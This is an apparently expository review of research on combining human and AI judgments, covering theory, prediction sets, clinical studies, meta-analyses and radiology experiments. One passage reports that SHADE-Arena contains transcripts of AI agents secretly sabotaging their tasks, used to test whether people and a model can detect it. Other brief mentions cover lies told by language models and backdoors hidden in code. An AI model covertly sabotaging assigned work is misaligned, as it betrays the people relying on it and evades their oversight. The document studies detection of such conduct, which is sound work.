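Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give a condition under which this can't happen. They consider a class of predictors that use only the AI's information, a class that use only the human's, and a joint class that use both. The condition is that whenever some predictor in the joint class has a lower squared error than always predicting the average outcome, some predictor in the AI's class or the human's class does too. This must hold for every possible distribution of the information and the outcome.

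The human and the AI must also meet a stronger requirement than conversation calibration. Across all the days on which one side gave a particular prediction and the other gave a particular reply, no predictor in the replying side's own class may have a lower squared error than the reply. If the human's class includes the predictions they would have made alone, a human who repeats the AI's prediction fails this requirement whenever those predictions would have had a lower squared error on such a set of days.

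If both conditions hold, the average squared error of the final predictions approaches or falls below that of the best predictor in the joint class as the number of days grows. The conversations must also get longer, but more slowly than the number of days grows. The proof uses a round in which neither side can improve on the current predictions. Among cases that share a prediction, no predictor in either separate class then beats a constant. By the first condition, no joint predictor beats a constant there either, so no joint predictor can improve on the current predictions.

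Weighted sums of the available information, with bounded weights, satisfy the first condition. The two-coin example fails it if the joint class includes the rule "yes if the coins match", because that rule predicts perfectly while neither coin alone helps. Collina and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary for this approach. For any three classes that violate it, some predictions are worse than the best joint predictor even though neither side can improve on them.

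By exchanging predictions, the human and the AI can reach a correct answer that no formula could compute from their two separate predictions. In the earlier example with three numbers, the separate forecasts of 5 and 2 don't determine the sum. But suppose the AI, which knows −1 and 3, sees the human's forecast of 5 and knows that they share the 3. It can then work out that the human's other number is 2 and reply with the correct sum, 4.

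### Why the accuracy theorem still holds

These guarantees are consistent with the theorem that every fixed rule, except always following one agent, can do worse than both agents. That theorem assumes only that each agent is calibrated on its own, whereas conversation calibration also takes the partner's prediction into account. In the 34-case population, a human who would have said 0.8 but sees the AI's 0.4 would have to reply 0 to satisfy conversation calibration. In the 22-case population, the reply would have to be 1. A fixed rule can't give both replies, but people and algorithms in the protocol can because they learn the outcome of every case and adjust.

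The choice of measure also partly explains these guarantees. When the human and the AI exchange probabilities, the guarantees concern squared error, under which even a simple average is reliable. When they exchange decisions instead, the guarantees cover a broad class of payoffs that includes accuracy, so the measure can't be the whole explanation. In both versions, the calibration condition takes the partner's last message into account.

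### Whether people can meet the conditions

Conversation calibration is easier to ensure for the AI than for the human. Collina and colleagues' 2024 paper provides an algorithm that converts any model into one that is approximately conversation calibrated with any partner, but the algorithm can't be applied to a doctor. A perfectly rational doctor with correct prior beliefs would meet the condition. One who counts shared information twice would not, and people are only roughly calibrated even when they work alone.

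Shi and colleagues tested a possible remedy on language models, not people. Two agents each saw half the map of a small maze and exchanged predictions about the next move. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities was no better than exchanging proposed moves. The researchers then used 100 other mazes to learn a correction that adjusted each stated probability based on the partner's previous one. After four rounds, the correction had at least doubled the share of mazes solved with every model.

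Much of that gain may come simply from the correct move being down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the learned correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5. In a separate test with small trained networks, Shi and colleagues deliberately made the predictions overconfident and pulled them towards the partner's last prediction. Performance fell over the rounds, and a correction that used both predictions recovered nearly all of the loss.

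A hospital could correct its doctors' stated probabilities in the same way if it had enough recorded conversations with known outcomes. The doctors wouldn't have to change how they think. But the correction uses only the exchanged numbers, so it can't recover what a doctor knew but never expressed.

### Limiting harm to people who were already right

Other guarantees set requirements for the AI but not for the human. The AI gives the human a set of candidate answers, such as three possible diagnoses. Some systems make the human choose from this set, which raises average accuracy but can exclude a correct answer that the human would have chosen alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and shows how to keep its frequency below a chosen limit under certain assumptions.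 The paper also finds a trade-off between limiting this harm and raising accuracy.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, an algorithm edits a set of answers proposed by a human, subject to two limits. If the human's set contains the true answer, the algorithm may remove it with probability at most ε, and if not, the algorithm must add it with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest sets that meet both limits use two cut-offs on the probability of each answer, one for keeping an answer the human proposed and another for adding a new one. The algorithm chooses the first cut-off from past cases where the human's set contained the true answer, and the second from past cases where it didn't.

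Meeting both limits doesn't guarantee an improvement. If the human's set contains the truth in a share c of cases, the final set is guaranteed to contain it in at least c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − δ) of cases. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, a human whose sets contain the truth 80% of the time is guaranteed at least 86%. A human at 95% is guaranteed only 92.75%, so an expert would need a stricter ε. Set size also matters, because a set that lists every possible answer does no harm but doesn't help either.

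Past cases become a poor guide when the human revises their set after seeing the AI's. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, handle this by adjusting the cut-offs after every case. Users define what counts as harm, for example that the AI's set omits the truth in any round when the human's set contains it. After a harmful case, the algorithm makes the AI's sets more inclusive by η(1 − ε) on a scale from 0 to 1, where η is a chosen step size. After any other case, it makes them less inclusive by ηε, to a minimum of 0.

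At a setting of 1, the AI keeps every answer that the human proposed and no harm can occur, so the setting never rises above 1 + η. This limits how far harmful cases can outnumber the target, and over T cases their share is at most

ε + (1 + η)/(ηT).

With a target of 5%, a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 cases, the guaranteed limit is 6.1%. The guarantee holds however people behave, even if they change their habits or try to mislead the system. A similar guarantee covers cases where the AI fails to supply an answer that the human missed.

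This limit is weaker in one respect than the one for a single round, because it counts harmful cases as a share of all cases. If the human's set contains the truth in only 10% of cases, a 5% limit lets the AI drop the truth in half of them. The guarantee also covers only the AI's sets. The human makes the final choice and may ignore a correct suggestion or abandon a correct answer.

In an experiment by Noorani and colleagues, 50 people estimated the number of shapes in briefly shown images over 1,000 trials, each time giving a range of three numbers. With one version of the AI, people whose initial range included the true number later dropped it in 35.3% of trials where the AI had done harm by the definition above, compared with 5.1% of the other trials. Difficult images may explain part of this difference, since they could mislead both the person and the AI. People were also randomly assigned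 to different versions of the AI, which gives better evidence. Those assigned to a version with a harm target of 30% abandoned correct answers more often than those assigned to one with a target of 5%.

### Learning how people respond to what they see

A hospital can also learn which display works best instead of limiting what the AI shows. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) observe in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* that people's answers depend on how the AI's advice is presented. For each case, their system decides whether to ask a human, what to show them and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It learns from past interactions to predict the final answer and the truth under each of these options. It then picks options with a low expected loss, which includes a penalty for using the human's time.

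Suppose that on a certain kind of scan the AI is right 82% of the time. Radiologists are right 80% of the time if they see no advice, 84% if they see the AI's probability, and 78% if they see only its yes-or-no answer. If a mistake adds 1 to the loss and using a radiologist's time adds 0.01, the best option is to show the probability and follow the radiologist. The expected loss is then 0.17, compared with 0.18 for the AI alone. If the radiologist's time adds 0.05 instead, the AI should decide alone. The system can switch without retraining because it factors in the radiologist's time only after it has learned how people respond.

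Gao and colleagues prove that the system's expected loss is at most a small margin above that of the best policy in a chosen class, for every cost and measure of error the system was built to handle. If the class includes both leaving every case to the AI and always asking a human without showing any advice, the system nearly matches the better of the two, counting the cost of asking. The guarantee doesn't require people to be calibrated or rational. In three tests, including one on recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI, the system did about as well as the alternatives or better.

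The guarantee requires records with enough examples of each display that the system might choose. A hospital that has always shown its radiologists the AI's probability can't learn from its own records what they would do without it. The guarantee also requires people to keep responding as they did in the records, and a radiologist who has since learned to distrust the software may not.

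## What recorded human and AI predictions show

Researchers can test combination rules without changing how anyone works. They record separate human and AI answers to the same cases, along with the correct answers, and apply the rules afterwards. One set of records is enough to compare hundreds of rules and to measure the most that any rule could gain by choosing between the two answers. The records can't show how people would behave if they saw the AI's answer before giving their own.

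### The room for gain

Shi and colleagues show that a rule that chooses between the human's answer and the AI's can beat the better individual by at most the share of cases that only the human gets right or the share that only the AI gets right, whichever is smaller. In their comparison of human committees with Sonnet, only the committees were right on 12.7% of questions and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so such a rule could beat Sonnet by at most 12.7 percentage points.

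This figure depends on how much the errors overlap as well as on the two accuracies. The committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%, so if their errors had been independent, the committees would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 0.625 × 0.347 = 21.7% of questions. The actual share was nine points lower because the committees and Sonnet tended to fail on the same questions.

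Guessing can also create room for gain that no combination rule can use. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and its partner answers by tossing a coin. The coin is right on half of the AI's errors, so the room for gain is 15 points, but nothing indicates when the coin is right. Shi and colleagues found that the committees' errors were less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). They conclude that people add more complementary information than a second model does. Some of the difference could come from guessing, though, because random errors also lower the correlation. Mistakes in the answer key can also add to the apparent room, and Shi and colleagues accepted datasets in which up to 10% of the reference answers might be wrong.

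### How much of the room rules have used

Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual search, long documents and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the AI's answer was the one it gave most often. The human answer was the majority view of three people from an online pool of fact-checkers, who were not experts in the subjects. They left out one source with 300 questions because the AI was already right on 98.3% of that source's test questions. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the rules' thresholds and tested the rules on the other 952.

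On these test questions, people scored 49.9%, the AI 68.9% and the best combination 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the AI. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a method that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored only about 78%.

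The rules used confidence to decide whether to follow the person or the AI, and they chose the AI on 93% to 99% of questions. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. One source, SHADE-Arena, contains transcripts of AI agents, some of which secretly sabotage their task. People and GPT-5-mini disagreed on 60% of these transcripts. Xu and colleagues consider this a great opportunity, but no rule for combining the unassisted answers of people and the AI gained anything. Much of the disagreement may have come from guessing. Sabotage occurred in 71 of the 106 transcripts, so always answering "suspicious" would have been right 67% of the time. The AI was right on 59%, and people were right on 42% of the transcripts in the test set.

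Shi and colleagues later tested rules in 260 configurations, which differed in the dataset, the measure of confidence, its calibration and the human–AI pairing. For each configuration, they reported whichever rule did best on the test questions, which biases the results in the rules' favor. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better member of the pair.

Patterns found in one set of records may also fail in another. Xu and colleagues noticed that people did well on questions that a single web search could answer, while GPT-5-mini did better when the answer required several linked facts. People were also better at spotting social manipulation, and the AI at spotting technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each new question and chose whether a human or the AI should answer.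 Its choices scored 4.6 points higher than the AI alone on a dataset of lies told by language models, but 6.9 points lower on questions about different cultures. Averaged over eight datasets, they scored 1.1 points lower than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When people see the AI's work

Xu and colleagues also collected new human answers to 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, this time with help from the AI. They kept 122 of these questions for testing.

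In the first method, called top-2 assistance, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly. People therefore gained mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers.

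In the second method, subtask delegation, the AI split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and answered them, asking the person for help where its confidence was below 0.8. It then assembled a final answer. By majority vote, delegation raised the score on long reading passages from 6 to 10 out of 16 but lowered it on graduate-level science from 6 to 1 out of 12. Delegation also got all 17 deception questions wrong, while random guessing would get about half right. For these, the AI had divided up the topic of each conversation, such as gardening, and none of the smaller questions was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Over all 122 questions, individual accuracy fell from 28.4% to 26.3%, although the paper's introduction describes an improvement.

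Neither method made the combination better. On the full test set, the best rules scored 69.3% with top-2 assistance and 69.2% with subtask delegation.

AI assistance can reduce the room for gain. In Shi and colleagues' data, unassisted committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while committees that had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%. This reduces the room for gain from 12.7 points to about 7.1. The assisted committees were 7.3 points more accurate on the questions Sonnet got right, so the two groups had nearly the same overall accuracy. Shi and colleagues can't confirm that they assigned people to the two conditions at random, so differences between the participants may explain part of this result.

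### Distorted photographs

Results on older image-classification data are more favourable. The confusion-matrix method also did well on ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues created for *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They distorted 1,200 photographs to four degrees, and 145 people sorted them into 16 categories, rating their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same photographs.

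Steyvers and colleagues used photographs with known answers to learn how to combine a person with a classifier. On the most distorted photographs, the combination was right 63.6% of the time when it used only the two answers, and 74.8% when it also used how confident each was and the mistakes each tended to make in particular categories. The classifier's confidence helped most, probably because the classifier gave a probability for every category, while the person rated their confidence only in the category they chose.

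Steyvers and colleagues compare a mixed pair with two people and with two classifiers, which is usually a higher bar than the better individual. Their formula for a pair's discriminability is the one given earlier for normally distributed signals. They use a correlation of 0.33 between a person and a classifier, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two classifiers. Let x be the classifier's discriminability divided by the person's. The mixed pair beats both other pairs if

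(1 + x² − 0.66x)/0.89 > 2/1.62 and (1 + x² − 0.66x)/0.89 > 2x²/1.71.

Both conditions hold when x is between about 0.79 and 1.39, the "relatively narrow band" that Steyvers and colleagues report. A person paired with a much weaker classifier would do better with a second person, and a much stronger classifier would do better with a second classifier. The band is narrow because the human-AI pair has to beat both of these alternatives. The same formula gives it at least a small gain over the better individual at almost any value of x.

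*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these answers with a simpler method, a logistic regression that weights each answer by its confidence. On the most distorted photographs, most of the classifiers were more accurate than people, but adding a person always improved a team of one or two classifiers. The paper also used 100 neuroscience abstracts, each paired with a version whose results GPT-4 had altered. Experts and three Llama 2 language models had to pick the original. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, and adding an expert again improved every team. Without the confidence ratings, the improvement from adding an expert was no longer reliable.

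It is unclear how far these results apply to current AI. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models available because people might have nothing to add to a vastly superior one. They also used the five classifiers from 2022. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) and *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* test their methods on these photographs with VGG-19, one of those five. None of this work shows whether people would still improve on a much stronger image classifier.

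### Seven clinical studies

In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the clinicians themselves combined their judgment with the AI's advice. The clinician's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were each either right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. The table shows how often each occurred when 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions.

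| Clinician at first | AI | Final decision | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 6,464 |
| right | right | wrong | 173 |
| right | wrong | right | 954 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 540 |
| wrong | right | right | 827 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 251 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 245 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 1,126 |
| Total | | | 10,580 |

The clinicians' first judgments were right 8,131 times, the AI's predictions 7,715 times and the final decisions 8,490 times. The final decisions were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the clinicians' first judgments and 7.3 points more accurate than the AI's predictions.

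The next table compares all seven studies. Its last two columns, calculated from the counts, show what clinicians did when exactly one of the two answers was right.

| Study | Clinician at first | AI | Final decision | Kept own right answer | Adopted AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
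| Endoscopy: small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

The last three studies achieved complementarity, and they are also the only ones in which the clinicians were initially more accurate than the AI. In the four failures, the counts suggest that clinicians would have done better by trusting the AI more. They kept about 85% or more of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, which is more than in two of the three successes, but they adopted at most 41% of the AI's right answers when their own were wrong. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute these failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

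The successes also call for some caution. In the colitis study, there were 70 more correct final decisions than correct first judgments. A net 37 of these came from cases where the clinician and the AI had agreed, since clinicians corrected 52 shared errors but abandoned 15 shared right answers. The AI's advice is unlikely to have made clinicians drop an answer it supported, so taking a second look may explain much of the gain. A comparison group that looked twice without AI could have tested this. The spinal study had the largest gain, but its 288 decisions concerned only 12 X-rays, so the result may not carry over to other X-rays.

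### Conditions that restate the definition

Campagner and colleagues explain these results with two conditions. Human correction holds if the human is right more often than wrong when the two disagree and the final decision matches the human's answer. In the colorectal study, the human was right in 954 of these cases and wrong in 251. Algorithmic correction is the same condition for disagreements where the final decision matches the AI's answer. The AI was right in 827 of these cases and wrong in 540. If the final decision always keeps an answer on which both agree, complementarity holds exactly when both conditions do.

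Because clinicians sometimes abandon a shared answer, the paper also gives a more general condition. Write 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order human, AI, final decision, so that n₁₀₁ is the number of cases in which only the AI was wrong. Complementarity then holds if and only if

n₁₀₁ − n₀₁₀ > n₁₁₀ − n₀₀₁ and n₀₁₁ − n₁₀₀ > n₁₁₀ − n₀₀₁.

A few lines of algebra show where this comes from. The final decision is right n₀₀₁ + n₀₁₁ + n₁₀₁ + n₁₁₁ times, and the AI is right n₀₁₀ + n₀₁₁ + n₁₁₀ + n₁₁₁ times. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves

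n₀₀₁ + n₁₀₁ − n₀₁₀ − n₁₁₀,

which is above zero exactly when the first inequality holds. Subtracting the human's total gives the second inequality in the same way. The general condition is therefore the definition of complementarity with its terms rearranged.

Anyone who can check the condition already has the final decisions and the true answers, and could directly compare the accuracy of the human, the AI and the combination. The condition therefore can't guarantee complementarity in advance, but it can help explain a result. In the colorectal study, 703 cases of the 775-case lead over the AI came from choosing the clinician's answer over the AI's, and 72 came from changing answers on which the two agreed. In the knee study, clinicians who rejected the AI's answer were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so this is the behaviour that training would have to change.

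Campagner and colleagues also misdescribe Peng and colleagues' theorem as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for rules that consider only the overall accuracy of the human and the AI. The theorem covers rules that receive both parties' probabilities for each case, and it shows that complementarity cannot be guaranteed, though it remains possible.

### What happens as AI improves

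Combining a human and an AI can improve accuracy most when the two are about equally accurate. Suppose a human is right on 80% of cases and the AI's errors are independent of the human's.

| AI's accuracy | Only the human right | Only the AI right | Room for gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 12% | 12 points |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 16 points |
| 90% | 8% | 18% | 8 points |
| 95% | 4% | 19% | 4 points |
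| 99% | 0.8% | 19.8% | 0.8 points |

While the AI is less accurate than the human, improving it increases how much the human can gain from it. Once the AI is more accurate, combining the two can't raise accuracy above the AI's own by more than the AI's error rate. This fits Amin and colleagues' model, in which a strong enough AI does better alone than the human it assists.

Published figures for the room for gain probably overstate what is typical, because researchers look for tasks on which AI still fails. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty sets of questions and required a screening model to score below 70%. The most common reason for rejecting a set was that AI already did too well on it. On one rejected test, which involved detecting backdoors hidden in computer programs, the screening model scored 95.8%, leaving room for a gain of at most 4.2 points. This selection makes sense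 for studying how to combine answers, but the 12.7 points therefore describe tasks chosen partly because AI did poorly on them.

How fast the room for improvement shrinks also depends on which errors the AI still makes. If an AI were wrong on only 5% of questions and people could still correct 36.7% of its errors, as Shi and colleagues' committees could for Sonnet, the room for improvement would be 1.8 percentage points. It would be smaller if the remaining questions were hard for everyone, and larger if the AI still missed questions that people get right. In forecasting data, Byun and Wilder found that human and AI errors did not naturally meet their conditions for a guaranteed gain.

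Even a little room for improvement can matter when errors are serious. For the 99% accurate AI in the table, the human could in principle correct eight of the ten errors in every 1,000 cases, but would also be wrong on 198 cases that the AI gets right. A rule would have to find the eight useful corrections among 206 disagreements. Letting the human decide any group of those disagreements would raise accuracy only if the human were right on more than half of the group.

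## What experiments and trials show

Researchers need an experiment to find out what people do after seeing an AI's answer. What the experiment can show depends on which results the researchers measure on the same cases.

| Measured on the same cases | What the comparison can establish |
|---|---|
| Humans alone, humans with AI | Whether AI support improves on humans |
| AI alone, humans with AI | Whether human involvement improves on the AI |
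| Humans alone, AI alone, humans with AI | Whether the two together achieve complementarity |
| Humans alone, AI alone | Which fixed rules would have beaten both, but not how people respond to advice |

Without the AI-only result, a combination that does worse than the AI alone can look like a success. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI advice, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the same researchers used the same procedure with photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The combination beat both, which is called complementarity. Both examples come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of many experiments.

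### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three results, with 370 comparisons in total. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores and corrected for small samples. The result is called Hedges' g. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

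| Average effect of combining | Compared with humans alone | Compared with the better individual |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| Humans better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| AI better than humans | +0.74 | −0.54 |

AI advice therefore helped people, but on average the combination still did worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). It did better than both only where people outperformed the AI. The seven clinical studies described earlier showed the same pattern.

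Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That may be true, but part of the pattern comes from the change of benchmark. When people are stronger, the benchmark is their own unaided score, so any benefit from advice counts as complementarity. When the AI is stronger, the benchmark is the AI's score, so people must first close the gap between their score and the AI's. Advice helped people more when the AI was stronger, by 0.74 compared with 0.46, but closed only a little over half of that gap.

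In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the meta-analysis is mainly evidence about giving people advice and shows little about averaging, deferral or other fixed rules. The effects also varied widely, and almost none of this variation was due to chance, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular clinic. The benchmark, which is the higher of the human's and the AI's measured scores, may also be slightly too high, because when the two are about equally good, the higher score is more likely to be the one inflated by luck.

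These experiments mostly predate today's AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023, but a larger analysis limited to generative AI still found a loss. In that analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

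Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, so about nine in ten could not have shown complementarity. The studies that measured the AI alone may be unusual. The agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, because only 30 papers were checked at each stage. Results were better where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is encouraging for deferral, but this is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways.

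*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors working through written cases scored 74% without OpenAI's GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who used it. Comparing only doctors with and without GPT-4 would have suggested that the model had little to offer.

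### Little chance to learn

The experiments may have underestimated what people can do with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, people judged 30 cases in a single session, without practice or being told the right answers. Only ten of the studies gave people feedback on outcomes.

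Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the average effect of combining them was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with effects of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people who never learn whether the answers were right can't find out which explanations to distrust.

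The evidence for this is still thin. The figure for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effects, and its margin of error includes zero. No study in the set varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so other features of those studies could explain the difference.

### Radiologists and the AI's probabilities

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows in detail how experts use an AI's predictions. The 227 radiologists judged cases from a pool of 324 past patients under four conditions: with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Most saw each patient only once. Another 33 judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart to let them forget the earlier readings. A further 35 judged 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

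Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with the AI by measuring how often each gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists.

Seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although they moved their own probabilities toward the AI's, shrinking the typical gap by 18%. Having the clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's probabilities improved their performance when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worsened it when the AI was uncertain.

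Agarwal and colleagues explain this by estimating how the radiologists updated their probabilities. In the best-fitting model, a radiologist's new log-odds are 0.88 times their own log-odds plus 0.26 times the logarithm of the AI's likelihood ratio. The radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray.

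Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates the probability of an abnormality at 0.2, while a calibrated AI gives 0.3 based on the same shadow. If the AI has detected nothing that the radiologist missed, the right probability is still 0.2. But 0.3 is well above the 10% base rate, so it looks like new evidence of disease, and the model predicts that the radiologist will raise the estimate to about 0.30.

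The consequences depend on the case. Agarwal and colleagues compared how the AI's prediction should have changed the human's judgment with how it should have changed that judgment if the AI's evidence were independent of the human's.

| If the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as independent | Share of readings | Effect of seeing the AI on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
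| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The average showed no improvement because the three effects, weighted by how common they are, almost exactly cancel. An average effect of zero can therefore include a large benefit for some patients and harm to others.

The remedy may differ between professions. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025) is an interview with Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, about this experiment and another on fact-checkers. The fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that was 95% sure, mainly because they overrated their own information. The radiologists judged their own information fairly well but underrated the AI's. Moehring suggests training people to weigh probabilities, or training an AI to focus on what people overlook, so that its evidence overlaps less with theirs.

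Until people learn to combine their own judgment with the AI's prediction well, dividing the cases between people and the AI works better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for one abnormality, airspace opacity, depending on how harmful a missed diagnosis is. Even if a missed diagnosis is considered very harmful, radiologists would decide only 51% of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to show them the prediction in many more cases.

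### Poor results and the impossibility theorem

Peng and colleagues' theorem covers only fixed rules, so disappointing experiments do not necessarily confirm it. People in those experiments may be misusing information that a better rule could exploit.

Using the radiology data, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula that predicts the expert panel's verdict from the unaided radiologist's probability and the AI's. Its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The two predictions together therefore contained more information than the AI's alone, but radiologists who saw the AI's output failed to use that extra information. AUC measures how well a method ranks patients, so the difference doesn't show how much accuracy would rise at a particular cut-off.

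The formula's success doesn't contradict the theorem either, because its weights come from known outcomes in the same population.

The theorem comes closer to explaining experiments without feedback. Someone who judges 30 cases and never learns an outcome can't tell how the AI's errors relate to their own, and a fixed rule lacks the same information. Berger, Burton and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that in some of these experiments even a perfectly rational participant couldn't have identified the right response. Blaming human bias in those cases is unfair, but the result still doesn't show that combining is hopeless, because someone who knew the outcomes might find a rule that works.

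Researchers can separate these explanations by collecting people's predictions both with and without the AI's advice. They can fit a rule that combines the unaided predictions with the AI's on some of the cases, then test it on the rest. If the rule beats both the person alone and the AI alone, but advised people don't, the problem lies in how people use the advice. If no rule beats both, the two sets of predictions may have little to add to each other.

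### Advice or independent judgments

Another option is to hide the AI's answer from the human. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary AI advice with a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This is a majority vote of two people and an AI, with the second person voting only to break ties.

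The method was more accurate than advice in all ten existing datasets it was applied to, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points in individual datasets and by 4.45 points overall. The datasets contain more than 41,000 judgments on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, criminal rearrest and other subjects. The next table shows what happened in the roughly one third of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

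| Disagreements | Cases per 100 | Advised person ends up right | Second person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 80% | 47% |
| Right answers per 100 cases | | 17.5 | 21 |

Advised people mostly stuck to their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt more when the AI was right. The second person had no earlier answer to stick to. But when the AI was wrong, the second person often made the same mistake, which suggests that some cases are hard for everyone.

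Averaged over the ten datasets, following the AI in every disagreement would have given 21 right answers per 100 cases, the same as asking the second person. The method therefore beats advice on average but hardly improves on the AI alone. Results varied between datasets, and where advised people already outperformed the AI, the method increased their lead.

If all errors are independent and each person is right with probability p, the method beats the AI exactly when the AI's accuracy is below

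p²/[p² + (1 − p)²].

If errors are independent, two people who are each right 75% of the time can therefore improve on an AI that is right up to 90% of the time. In one of the ten datasets, on fake hotel reviews, people were right only 51% of the time, which lowers the limit to 52%. The AI was right 87% of the time, and the method would be right only about 69% of the time, even with independent errors. Real errors usually overlap, which lowers the limit further. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion paper on the same method, finds that the method's success appears to depend on uncorrelated decisions. The method is a majority vote, so it is also among the rules that the impossibility theorem excludes.

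The comparison with advice isn't quite fair, because the method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The average is about one third, so each additional right answer takes seven or eight extra judgments. Two people who both saw the AI's advice might also do better than one. Berger and colleagues recombined judgments from earlier experiments, so the people breaking ties didn't know they were doing so. A senior doctor who knows that a case is disputed may look at it more carefully.

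*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found this method superior to conventional reading.

### The Swedish mammography trial

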